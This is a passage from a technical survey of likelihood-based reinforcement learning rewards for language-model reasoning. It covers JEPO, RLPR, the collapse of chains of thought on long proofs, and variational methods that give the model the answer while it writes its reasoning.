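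The model that computes the reward is frozen, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing more useful plans, not by learning the style of the books or memorising chapters. VR-CLI therefore has no counterpart to JEPO's supervised term, and the model that writes the chapters does not improve.

Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, to reduce the risk that the models had already seen them. They trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 books and kept four books for testing. For the human study, they drew five chapter positions from each test book and had each version of Qwen2.5-7B write a continuation. They recruited readers online who worked in creative writing and had English as their primary language. The readers saw the story information and two continuations, and chose between them on plot, creativity, development, language, characters and overall preference. Each comparison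 between two versions of the system covered 20 pairs, and one reader judged each pair.

| Trained planner compared with | Overall | Creativity | Plot | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% | 81.2% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Plan from the untrained model | 64.7% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| SFT on the chapters | 90.0% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The figures are estimated probabilities that a reader prefers the continuation based on the trained planner. SFT was a weak baseline because it had overfitted the small dataset and often repeated itself. The comparison with the untrained planner isolates the effect of the reward, but it gives only weak evidence that the reward helped. The 64.7% figure corresponds to 11 wins out of 17, presumably with the other three pairs tied, and at least 11 wins would happen by chance about 17% of the time. The evidence against no plan is stronger, since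 76.5% corresponds to 13 wins out of 17, and at least 13 wins would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time.

The size of the improvement, I, also correlated with readers' choices, though only moderately (0.33 over 60 pairs). Readers' choices are better evidence about long text than a likelihood alone, because people read the output. They do not show that the chapters were good in absolute terms, because Gurung and Lapata compared the models only with one another. They did this because readers in early trials almost always preferred the author's own chapter.

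A plan can raise the likelihood of a chapter without containing anything specific to that chapter. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) therefore adds a contrastive term to VR-CLI that lowers the reward if the plan also makes a random chapter from another book more likely. A remark such as "the chapter is interesting" should then receive little reward, because it fits both chapters equally.

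### Credit for other answers and for single tokens

Three methods from 2026 keep the likelihood but change what receives credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) scores the answer a that the model wrote. The reward is the expected probability of the reference answer, given that the model has produced a:

r(a) = E[ π(a* | x, c) | a ]

The average is over the chains that could have led to the answer a, so an answer scores well if it tends to come from the same chains as the reference. Suppose the reference is 14 and the policy writes two chains equally often. After the first, it answers 14 with probability 0.8 and 13 with probability 0.2. After the second, it answers 14 and 13 with probability 0.1 each and 94 with probability 0.8. The rewards are then 0.72 for 14, 0.57 for 13 and 0.10 for 94.

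A correct answer in different words would also earn a good reward under this scheme, but not under exact matching. However, the wrong answer 13 still earns more than half, because it comes from a small slip at the end of good reasoning. The paper's examples have reference answers such as "2", "No" and "14". The reward would vanish on a long proof, as VeriFree's does, because it is still an average of raw probabilities.

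*DARL* (2026) encourages the model to explore different answers consistent with the reference, so that it does not overfit to one wording. It reports gains of 1.79 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 1.22 on Minerva (quantitative problems) and 7.03 on the 2024 AIME (a mathematics competition). These gains match the differences between its scores and RLPR's published scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Over the six benchmarks that both papers report, the average rises from 50.0% to 51.3%, mostly because of the AIME, which has only 30 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and GPQA is multiple choice, so the benchmarks hardly test a method meant for tasks with many valid answers.

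The rewards described so far give every token in a chain the same credit. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps a likelihood reward for the whole reply and adds a score for each token. To compute these scores, the program adds the reference answer to the prompt and runs the model again over its finished reply. In the circle problem, with the answer 33 in the prompt, the model should assign a higher probability to the correct step (y + 3)² than to a slip such as (y + 6)². The scores then adjust the strength of the update for each token. This takes one more forward pass per reply than a likelihood reward alone, and two more than GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1. The prompts require a final answer in a box, a format for short results.

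## Why the chain of thought disappeared when log-probability rewards were tested on long answers

Likelihood rewards are based on the assumption that a good chain of thought makes the reference answer easier to predict. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested this on short and long answers in a February 2026 paper. The chains helped on short answers, but on long answers, training with log-probability rewards cut them to a few tokens, and the models predicted the answers no better than models trained without a chain.

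The study compares seven training methods. The two baselines are RLVR with exact matching and SFT from the prompt directly to the answer. The other five are JEPO and four rewards based on the likelihood of the reference answer: its log-probability, its log-probability divided by its length, its raw probability (as in VeriFree), and its mean token probability (as in RLPR, but without its clipping).

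The models were again Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The short answers came from MATH and DeepScaleR. The long answers came from NuminaProof, about 50,000 proofs from the Numina collection, and Alpaca, about 50,000 general instructions with example responses. RLVR ran only on the short answers, because no program could check the long ones.

### Three measures on short answers

The table gives the results for Llama on MATH with 32 chains per prompt. JEPO is missing because it was tested only with groups of four chains. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, so lower is better.

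| Method | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Chain length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.29 | 327 |
| RLVR | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | 321 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 299 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 | 303 |
| Raw probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 314 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 | 320 |
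| SFT | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 5 |

With greedy decoding, the five reinforcement learning methods score within 1.5 points of each other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the likelihood rewards beat RLVR on this measure, but their figures show this for only three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The exception is Qwen on DeepScaleR, where the log-probability reward scored 37.9% and RLVR 38.3%. Differences this small mean little with only two runs per method.

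The other two measures separate the methods clearly, and they rank them in nearly opposite orders. RLVR is almost 7 points ahead of the log-probability reward with sampling, but its perplexity is six times as high. A simplified example shows how both can happen at the same greedy accuracy. Imagine two models answering 100 problems with one-token answers:

- The first model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 on 43 problems and 0.01 on the other 57.
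- The second gives it 0.65 on the same 43 problems and 0.12 on the other 57, where some wrong answer is more probable.

Both models score 43% with greedy decoding, but with sampling the first scores 42.7% and the second 34.8%. Perplexity, which depends heavily on the 57 failures, is 13.9 for the first model and 4.0 for the second.

RLVR and the raw probability reward push a model towards the first pattern, while the log-probability reward pushes it towards the second. The difference was largest for Qwen on DeepScaleR, where RLVR raised perplexity from 13 to 35. The log-probability reward reached almost the same greedy accuracy there with a perplexity of 1.8.

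Llama's perplexity on MATH was 2.63 after SFT without a chain of thought and 2.21 after training with the log-probability reward, so reasoning made the short answers easier to predict as well as more often correct.

### Long answers and the vanishing chain

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of held-out reference answers. Each table cell gives this log-probability (closer to zero is better), then the average chain length in tokens. All methods used four chains per prompt except SFT, which used none.

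| Method | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.287 / 474 | −1.184 / 226 | −1.349 / 134 | −1.397 / 84 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 / 9 | −1.017 / 5 | −0.940 / 14 | −0.890 / 17 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.118 / 9 | −1.024 / 9 | −0.945 / 14 | −0.893 / 14 |
| JEPO | −1.110 / 34 | −1.022 / 14 | −0.944 / 15 | −0.898 / 17 |
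| Mean token probability | −1.116 / 9 | −1.022 / 10 | −0.951 / 9 | −0.899 / 15 |
| Raw probability | −1.286 / 470 | −1.186 / 225 | −1.577 / 59 | −1.298 / 17 |
| SFT | −1.113 / 5 | −1.017 / 5 | −0.938 / 5 | −0.890 / 5 |

With the raw probability reward, the models learned nothing about proofs, as expected when the reward for a whole proof is practically zero. Their chains of thought also stayed at their original length. On Alpaca, the reward changed the models but did not reliably improve them. Most of Alpaca's answers are long, but the few short ones may have dominated training because their probabilities are large enough to give a meaningful reward.

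The other likelihood rewards and JEPO all scored close to SFT, and all lost their chains of thought. The listed lengths include formatting tokens, which account for SFT's 5 tokens. Llama's 9 tokens on NuminaProof therefore leave about four words of reasoning, and Qwen's 5 leave none. JEPO kept 34 tokens with Llama and scored slightly above SFT, but its lead of 0.002 per token adds only 0.7 to the log-probability of a 300-token proof, compared with about 52 from training as a whole. JEPO scored slightly below SFT in the other three combinations of model and dataset.

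Once the chain has gone, the update is almost the same as SFT's. Suppose that the policy writes the same short phrase c₀ for every sample. The reference answer then has the same log-probability after all four chains, so every advantage is zero and the policy-gradient term vanishes. All that remains is the supervised term:

∇ log π(a* | x, c₀)

This is the SFT gradient with a few constant tokens between the problem and the proof. The update cannot bring the chain back because it can only reinforce longer chains that the policy generates, and the policy no longer generates any.

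### Why shorter chains scored better at first

Log-probability rewards also shortened the chains early in training on short answers, but the chains then grew back. For Llama on DeepScaleR, they ended at 437 tokens, longer than the original 355. To find the cause of the initial drop, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems from one dataset. They then measured the correlation between a chain's length and the log-probability of the reference answer following that chain.

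They calculated the correlation in two ways, once over all the chains and once within each problem, then averaged across problems. On NuminaProof, the overall correlation was close to zero and slightly positive, but the average within problems was clearly negative. This can happen when problems differ in both their typical chain length and their typical log-probability. Suppose that one problem has chains of 500 and 600 tokens, with proof log-probabilities of −0.9 and −1.0 per token, and another has chains of 200 and 300 tokens, with −1.4 and −1.5. Over all four chains, longer chains tend to have higher log-probabilities, but within each problem the longer chain has the lower log-probability.

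Only the correlation within problems matters for training, because the leave-one-out baseline compares each chain with others for the same prompt. The drop was fast. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took the first 40 updates as the initial drop, and at eight prompts per update, the model had seen only 320 problems by then.

The same analysis helps explain why the raw probability reward did not shorten chains on MATH. Within problems, chain length had a slightly positive correlation with the answer's probability but a negative one with its log-probability. Many of the differences in log-probability involve answers that are very unlikely after any chain. A drop in log-probability from −7 to −10 is a large penalty under a logarithmic reward, but it lowers the raw probability by less than 0.001.

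The negative correlation between log-probability and chain length explains why the chains initially got shorter on proofs. It doesn't explain why they never grew back, since the same correlation held on MATH, where they did. The difference must be that longer chains began to help on MATH once the model had learned to use them, but apparently never did on proofs.

### Three attempts to keep the chain

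Kwiatkowski and colleagues first added a KL penalty, which their main runs on long answers did not have, and tried increasing its strength. They also tried a length penalty, an extra reward for a chain of |c| tokens with a threshold l₀:

r · min(|c| − l₀, 0)

A chain shorter than the threshold loses r in reward for each missing token. The researchers tried thresholds of 100, 150, 300 and 500 tokens. To choose r, they divided the rise in validation reward during the first 40 updates of the original run by the fall in chain length. For example, if the reward had risen by 0.15 while the chains shortened by 450 tokens, r would be 1/3,000. With a threshold of 300, a ten-token chain would then lose about 0.10.

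This calibration probably makes the penalty too strong. The reward rose partly because the supervised term was teaching the model to write the answers, which would have happened at any chain length. The model can also avoid the penalty by writing 300 tokens of either reasoning or padding.

Both penalties preserved the chains of thought but lowered the log-probability of the reference answers. Stronger penalties produced longer chains and worse predictions. This pattern held for both models on both long-form datasets.

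The third attempt started from the observation that, before training, the model predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after a chain of its own. The mere presence of a chain seemed to hurt prediction, perhaps because it separated the answer from the question. So Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave Llama a warm start on proofs. They had the original model write a fixed set of chains, placed each reference proof after its chain, and trained the model to predict only the proof. The model got used to writing proofs after chains but did not learn to write different chains. They then trained this model with JEPO and the two log-probability rewards.

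The chains still became much shorter, but they settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, which supports the idea that an unfamiliar chain hurts predictions. Yet perplexity was only close to that of SFT runs with the same amount of compute as the reinforcement learning runs, and no better, even though nothing forced the model to keep its chains.

The warm start is the most informative of the three attempts because it preserved the chains without a penalty, which could itself have caused the poor results in the attempts that used one. The chains still brought no measurable benefit. Training therefore seems to remove them because they do not help to predict the proof, and their disappearance does not seem to be the cause of the poor results.

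### Possible explanations

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses but no complete explanation. The first is that long chains take longer to train. Every token in a chain gets the same credit, so the more tokens there are, the harder it is to tell which ones mattered. Short chains would then have an early lead that disappears once the long ones improve, which fits the fall and recovery on short answers.

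They raise two objections to this hypothesis themselves. The first is that it does not explain why chains became shorter on MATH with log-probabilities but not with raw probabilities. Their correlation analysis largely answers this objection, because only the logarithmic reward favoured short chains at the start. The second objection is more serious. If long chains only needed time, the length penalty should have provided it, and performance should eventually have improved. Performance did not improve, although the runs may have been too short to tell.

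The second hypothesis is that the model can do hidden reasoning while it predicts a long answer. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and some of what it computes for one part of an answer can help with a later part. A 300-token proof gives it 300 such steps, but an answer like "33" gives it only one or two, so it needs a written chain for the short answer. A simpler version, without hidden reasoning, is that a proof already contains its own working. The model sees the earlier steps of the reference proof when it predicts each new one, so a chain that repeats those steps adds little.

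The second hypothesis, that a long answer leaves nothing for a chain to do, explains why even the surviving chains did not help after the warm start. The main evidence against it is JEPO's reported advantage over SFT on proofs, since JEPO should have had no advantage if the hypothesis were right. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis on datasets with answers of intermediate length, which would show whether chains stop being useful once answers reach a certain length.

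A similar collapse on short labels suggests that the chain of thought can disappear even when answers are not long. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward to train a model to make judgements against subjective criteria. The model improved faster when it guessed the label directly than when it reasoned first, and after about 70 steps its replies became much shorter. A label is too short to hide reasoning in, but as with the proofs, the chain did not raise the reward. Training with a length penalty did not fix the problem for Qwen there either, but it brought consistent gains for Mistral, so the outcome also depends on the model.

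### The disagreement with JEPO's result on proofs

Tang and colleagues had found that JEPO reached a better test likelihood than SFT on proofs from the same Numina collection. The two studies differ in almost every setting that might matter.

| Setting | Tang and colleagues | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, 3B |
| Prompts per update | 128 (8B) or 64 (70B) | 8 |
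| Chains per prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Length of training | about ten times as long | — |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0 in the main runs |
| Advantages | rescaled and clipped | leave-one-out baseline only |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the critical differences are that Tang and colleagues trained for longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. They say they might have reproduced JEPO's advantage with much more compute. This is plausible, because each of their updates used 32 chains, compared with 512 for Tang and colleagues' 8B model. Their gradient estimates were therefore noisier, and their higher learning rate made each step larger. If early rewards favor short chains, a policy that changes quickly may stop writing long ones before it has learned to make them useful. Larger models may also write better outlines from the start.

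Rescaling the advantages is a less likely explanation. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length also keeps the advantages small, and the chains collapsed under that reward too. The KL penalty doesn't seem to be the explanation either, since adding one at 3B preserved the chains but lowered likelihood.

Tang and colleagues do not report how long their chains were on proofs, but they describe them as high-level outlines, which suggests that the chains did not disappear. JEPO's advantage over SFT also suggests this, because JEPO with a constant chain would have been close to SFT. But part of that advantage may come from a weak SFT baseline and from comparing the methods by epochs. The advantage did not appear in the warm-start experiment, which used equal compute.

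Both results can be correct if chains help on proofs only for larger models or after long training. Repeating the 8B experiment with chain lengths reported, and with SFT given its own learning rate and the same compute, would do much to resolve the disagreement. It would also help to score each test proof after the model's own chain, after no chain, and after a chain written for a different problem. If the three scores were about the same, the chains would not be helping the model predict the proofs.

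### Later proposals for repair

Rewarding a chain only when it does better than no chain, as RLPR's clipped reward does, might prevent the collapse. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to other likelihood rewards in a method called Native Reasoning Training. If every chain for a prompt does worse than no chain, as may often happen with proofs before training, they all earn zero and the update does not favour the shorter ones. This removes the early pressure to shorten the chains, though it does not make any chain useful.

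Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse of the chain of thought, when the reward is the mean token probability, to easy tokens. Suppose a 300-token proof has 270 easy tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 without a chain, and 30 hard tokens, each with a probability of 0.05. A chain that identifies the right approach might triple the probability of the hard tokens to 0.15, but also interrupt the text and lower the easy ones to 0.93. The mean then falls from 0.860 to 0.852, so the useful chain scores worse than an empty one. To fix this, they give hard tokens more weight. If each token is weighted by the inverse of its probability without a chain, the same chain raises the score by 18%.

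This diagnosis does not extend to the log-probability reward, which already puts great weight on unlikely tokens. In the example, that reward rises from −103.7 to −76.5, which strongly favours the useful chain. Yet the chains also collapsed under it in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, so easy tokens cannot be the whole cause.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 question-answer pairs from a general instruction dataset. They report that their method outperformed SFT and earlier likelihood rewards on reasoning benchmarks and strongly resisted collapse. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that chains of thought help a model write proofs, because Wang and colleagues did not repeat the NuminaProof comparison.

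In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem that long chains can cause. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two question sets with short answers, they found that as chains got longer, the probability of the reference answer differed less between chains that ended in a right answer and chains that ended in a wrong one. The rewards within a group also became more alike. Methods that divide advantages by the group's standard deviation then magnify differences that are only weakly related to the quality of the reasoning.

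Kao and colleagues support this with a theorem, but it rests on a strong assumption. They split the log-probability of the answer into a part that depends only on length and a remainder that depends on the particular chain. They then assume that, for chains of similar length, the differences between remainders shrink to zero as the chains get longer. When two chains have equal length, the difference between their remainders is exactly the difference between their log-probability rewards. Because the assumption is so close to the conclusion, the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

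Their remedy avoids prompts that are likely to produce nearly identical rewards, and penalises unnecessarily long chains when the rewards are close together. It beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4 percentage points. On long proofs, where log-probability rewards already shrink the chain towards zero length, the penalty could shorten it further.

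## Learning which reasoning would have led to the answer

Most likelihood methods sample chains of thought from the prompt alone, which wastes samples when a problem is too hard for any of the chains to help. The alternative is to use the answer to find chains that lead to it, then train the policy to write such chains without seeing the answer.

The idea comes from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for models with hidden variables. EM alternates between two steps. The expectation step holds the policy fixed and computes each chain's posterior probability given the reference answer. The maximisation step trains the policy as if the dataset contained those chains, each weighted by that probability.

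In the earlier two-chain example, the good chain had a posterior probability of 99.75%. If the maximisation step fits the posterior exactly, the policy then writes that chain 99.75% of the time, which raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.20 to 0.40.

EM works because the gradient of the log-likelihood is an average over the posterior:

∇ log π(a* | x) = E_posterior[ ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, c) ]

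The expression inside the brackets is the ordinary supervised gradient for a chain followed by its answer. Sampling chains from the posterior is difficult.

### STaR and TRICE

The simplest approximation is to let the policy write complete replies and keep those with the correct answer. If "correct" means an exact match, the reasoning chains in those replies are true samples from the posterior. However, a problem that the policy never solves yields no samples.

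Zelikman and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with STaR. When the model fails a problem, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning ends in the right answer, STaR keeps it, removes the hint, and fine-tunes the model on everything it has kept. This filter is weak for hinted reasoning, which can pass by repeating the hint. STaR also doesn't account for how likely the model would be to write that reasoning without the hint, which is one of the two factors in the posterior.

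Hoffman and colleagues' TRICE, from 2023, stays closer to the posterior. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by repeatedly revising a current sample. TRICE stores one chain of thought for each training problem. The model regularly writes a new one from the prompt alone, and if the new one leads to the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the old one stays, so a problem that the model has solved once continues to contribute to training.

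Both methods need a correctness check, which no program can supply for a prose proof. One can instead sample several chains from the policy and weight each by the probability of the reference answer given that chain. Multi-sample JEPO's supervised term already uses these weights. This weighting can only favor chains that the policy already writes.

### Copying the answer and justifying it backwards

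A model with the answer in its prompt can write reasoning chains that the policy would not have found, but some of them are useless. Given the answer 33 to the circle problem, a model could write "Take c = 33. Then the squared radius is 34 − 33 = 1, as required." The argument is valid and makes "33" almost certain to come next, but without the answer, a model would have no reason to start from 33. A policy trained on such chains learns to guess a value and then justify it. If the answer is a proof, the model can copy whole paragraphs of it into the chain.

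In principle, the ELBO's KL penalty removes the incentive to copy the answer into the chain. Suppose a 300-token proof has a log-probability of −333 after the policy's own chains. If the answer-aware model copies the proof into the chain, the proof's log-probability after that chain might rise to −3. But the policy is about as unlikely to write those 300 tokens in its chain as in its answer, so the penalty is about 333 and the bound is about −336, slightly lower than the −333 without copying.

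This protection depends on the weight of the penalty. JEPO gives its own KL penalty a weight of 0.001. At that weight, copying the proof would incur a penalty of about 0.3 and gain 330. JEPO can use such a low weight because its policy writes its chains without access to the answer.

### Variational Reasoning

In *Variational Reasoning*, Zhou and colleagues train a second language model, q, to write the reasoning from the question and a correct answer. In their pilot runs, training q directly on the ELBO did not work as expected. They warn that q can learn shortcuts, such as leaking tokens of the answer into the reasoning.

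Maximising the ELBO over q minimises KL(q, posterior), which is an average over chains sampled from q. Zhou and colleagues instead minimise KL(posterior, q), the forward KL divergence, which is an average over chains from the posterior. To estimate it, the policy generates several chains from the question alone, and q is trained to reproduce them, with more weight on those that lead to correct answers. This guards against leakage because q learns from chains written without access to the answer. However, q learns nothing from a question on which every chain fails, so it has to generalise from questions that the policy can sometimes solve.

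Next, q writes chains for training the policy. The multi-sample bound gives each chain a share of the total weight in proportion to

ρ = π(c | x) / q(c | x, a*) · π(correct | x, c)

The ratio lowers the weight of chains that are likely under q but not under the policy, so it should also help guard against leakage. However, it becomes extremely noisy over thousands of tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore take its |c|-th root, where |c| is the number of tokens in the chain, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

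Taking the root removes most of the protection against leakage. Suppose that a 2,000-token chain reveals the answer in one phrase that q is a million times as likely to write as the policy, and that the two models agree on every other token. The full ratio is 10⁻⁶, but its 2,000th root is 0.993, so the chain loses less than 1% of its weight. Preventing leakage then depends mainly on how q was trained.

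The main version estimates the other factor, the probability of a correct answer, by sampling eight answers after each chain of thought and checking them with a program. Another version needs no checker and uses the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the dataset's answer.

### Does a reward of 0 or 1 favour easy questions?

The same analysis leads Zhou and colleagues to a claim about RLVR. Let P be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. With a reward of 0 or 1, the gradient for the chain of thought is

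−P · ∇ KL( posterior, π )

with the posterior held fixed. RLVR thus pulls the policy towards the successful chains, as EM does, but multiplies the pull by P. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor to √(P / (1 − P)). Both factors grow with accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that both methods are biased towards easier questions. Maximum likelihood has a factor of 1 for every question.

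The update depends on both the factor and the KL gradient, which shrinks as the policy approaches the posterior. The table shows both effects for a policy that chooses between a chain that always succeeds and one that always fails. The size of the update is the change in the log-odds of the successful chain.

| P | Factor, RLVR | Factor, GRPO | Update, RLVR | Update, GRPO | Update, maximum likelihood |
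|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In this example, GRPO makes equally large updates on a question that the policy solves 10% of the time and on one that it solves 90% of the time, and it makes the largest updates on questions of medium difficulty. The claim holds relative to maximum likelihood, but it does not mean that RLVR learns most from the easiest questions.

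### What the second model adds

Zhou and colleagues trained on 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, each with a long chain of thought from a stronger model. The baseline is SFT on those chains. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on five sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT on recorded chains | Variational Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
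| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.4 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.3 | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

The 4B model also improved over SFT on a group of tests covering programming, science and general knowledge, from 40.4% to 46.1%. The version without a checker did almost as well, scoring 55.2% in mathematics and 45.6% on the other tests.

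The final training set combined the recorded chains with the best chain from q for each problem, so it was twice as large as the baseline's. The extra data alone does not explain the gain, because when the initial reasoning model wrote the additional chains without the answer, the 4B model scored only 48.2% in mathematics, less than with SFT alone. Access to the answer raised the score by 7.5 points.

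These experiments did use long reference answers, at least as hints. In a published example, q receives a written solution of several paragraphs to a multiple-choice geometry question. Its chain starts "Okay, let me try to figure out this problem" and works through the options as if q had not seen the solution, but repeats the solution's main argument, including the division of 360 degrees by 4. It is hard to tell from such a chain whether the model found the argument or paraphrased it. The tests all had short answers or code that a program could check, so they provide little evidence about the quality of long answers, even though training used long solutions.

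The experiments also started from recorded reasoning, which most collections of proofs lack. The initial reasoning model was trained on this reasoning before any answer-aware sampling began.

### Coupled Variational RL

*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, published in December 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, uses one model with two prompt formats instead of two models. In the normal format, the model reasons and then answers. In the answer-aware format, it is given the reference answer and then writes the reasoning. Each training example uses one of the two formats, picked at random. The reward is the log-probability of the reference answer given the reasoning, computed in the normal format.

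To keep the two formats together, the method, CoVRL, optimises a mixture of them. At each position in the chain, the mixture gives a token the average of its two probabilities:

m(token) = ½ · π(token | x, chain so far) + ½ · q(token | x, a*, chain so far)

The program samples whole chains from one format or the other, because averaging at every token would slow generation. It corrects for the difference by multiplying each token's update by m divided by the token's probability under the format used to generate it. A KL penalty keeps the mixture close to the normal format. Unlike in single-sample JEPO, the supervised term for the reference answer uses only chains with a positive advantage.

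Suppose that in the circle problem the answer-aware format opens with "33" with probability 0.9, and the normal format with probability 0.0001. The mixture gives it 0.45. The correction barely discourages this leak, because it multiplies the token's update by 0.45/0.9, or one half, and the multiplier can never be lower than that for a token from the answer-aware format. The KL penalty discourages the leak much more. At this position it is about 3.5, which exceeds the 1.2 the leak would gain by raising the probability of "33" as the answer from 0.3 to nearly 1.

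However, the objective allows the penalty to shrink in two ways. The model can stop opening with the answer in the answer-aware format, or it can learn to open with the answer in the normal format, which on a training problem is just memorisation.

In an ablation, reducing the weight of the penalty to 0.1 lowered average accuracy from 50.2% to 27.4%, below the untrained model's 37.8%. The two formats diverged and training became unstable. This fits the argument that a weak penalty makes leakage more likely, but the researchers did not measure how often chains contained the answer. Answer-aware chains consistently received higher rewards than normal ones, which either better reasoning or copied answers would produce.

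CoVRL trained on non-mathematical questions from WebInstruct. The comparison below uses Qwen2.5-7B and the same training settings throughout, and reports accuracy in per cent. RAVR, another variational method, samples reasoning chains from the answer-aware format and rewards a chain only if it beats the average chain from the normal format.

| Method | Average of nine benchmarks | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA |
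|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 36.7 | 44.7 | 26.1 |
| JEPO, single-sample | 46.5 | 42.7 | 57.6 | 31.6 |
| VeriFree | 47.1 | 44.1 | 59.5 | 28.9 |
| RAVR | 47.8 | 44.5 | 61.2 | 30.2 |
| RLPR | 47.9 | 44.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| CoVRL | 50.2 | 46.5 | 66.3 | 30.4 |

CoVRL improves scores by 12.4 points, and JEPO improves them by 8.7 without using the answer to write chains. RAVR does no better than RLPR, so answer-aware sampling is not enough by itself. The proportion of each chain format also matters. An even split worked best, and 10% normal chains worked better than 90%. At 90%, the chains became shorter during training, which the researchers attribute to the model reducing the KL penalty when it could not easily raise the reward.

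CoVRL also improved larger and newer base models, by 14.0 points for Qwen2.5-14B, 8.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.4 for Qwen3-14B. The gains were smaller, at 4.0 and 0.9 points, for the versions of the two Qwen3 models that had already been through reasoning training. All nine benchmarks have short answers, and the paper does not give the length of the reference answers used in training.

### Successors in 2026

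A model that is shown the answer may ignore it instead of copying it. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, gave a separate model the answer and trained it on the policy's successful reasoning chains. The model tended to disregard the answer it was given and sometimes wrote chains that led to a wrong one. Korman added a contrastive term to the loss that trains the model to give successful chains a higher average log-probability per token than failed ones, by a set margin.

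The policy then learned only from chains after which it produced the correct answer itself. Korman concedes that a chain that only repeats the answer would pass this test. The policy's later performance on unseen problems, without the answer, is better evidence. On hard problems in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, one round of this training raised the success rate of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 8% to 19%. Further GRPO training reached 23%, but it required generating new replies at every step.

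The answer-aware model helped much more on Countdown than on GSM8K. On hard Countdown problems, 45% of its chains led the policy to a correct answer, compared with 9% of the policy's own chains. On hard GSM8K problems, the figures were 15% and 7%. Korman attributes the difference to Countdown answers being full arithmetic expressions, which reveal much more of the solution than a single number does. A proof reveals even more, which makes it a better guide for reasoning backwards but also easier to copy.

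*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) gives the model only the beginning of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. The model trains on the result if it is correct and on the reference solution otherwise. The model cannot work backwards from the ending because it does not see it while writing, but the method needs a correctness check and a reference that includes the reasoning.

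### The cost compared with JEPO

CoVRL takes modestly longer to train than GRPO. With 32 GPUs, a training step took 36.1 seconds, compared with 30.3 for GRPO. The policy update took almost twice as long because it covers both formats, but generating the chains took up most of each step with both methods. For short answers, the extra time seems worthwhile because CoVRL scored 3.7 points higher than single-sample JEPO, although the comparison did not include JEPO's multi-sample version.

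Variational Reasoning takes considerably more computation. Zhou and colleagues trained an initial reasoning model for three epochs and q for ten, and had q write eight chains for each problem. For their main version, they then sampled eight answers after each chain, more than a million in total, before the final training.

For proofs, JEPO's simpler bound has an advantage that these comparisons do not capture. The model writes its chains without seeing the answer, so they cannot leak it. Answer-aware sampling is more useful on proofs that the policy rarely gets close to, but the full KL penalty is hardest to apply there. A difference of 0.02 per token between the two distributions adds up to 40 over a 2,000-token chain, so a legitimate but unfamiliar argument can incur a larger penalty than a short leak of the answer.

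## What likelihood and confidence rewards fail to measure

A likelihood reward treats the reference answer as the only right answer. This is nearly true for a short answer such as "33", but a reference proof is only one of many good proofs, and it may contain mistakes.

### One theorem, two proofs

The theorem that n² + n is even for every integer n has more than one proof. The reference proof might factor n² + n as n(n + 1), which is even because one of two consecutive integers is always even. Another proof uses cases. If n is even, n² and n are both even, and if n is odd, both are odd, so the sum is even either way.

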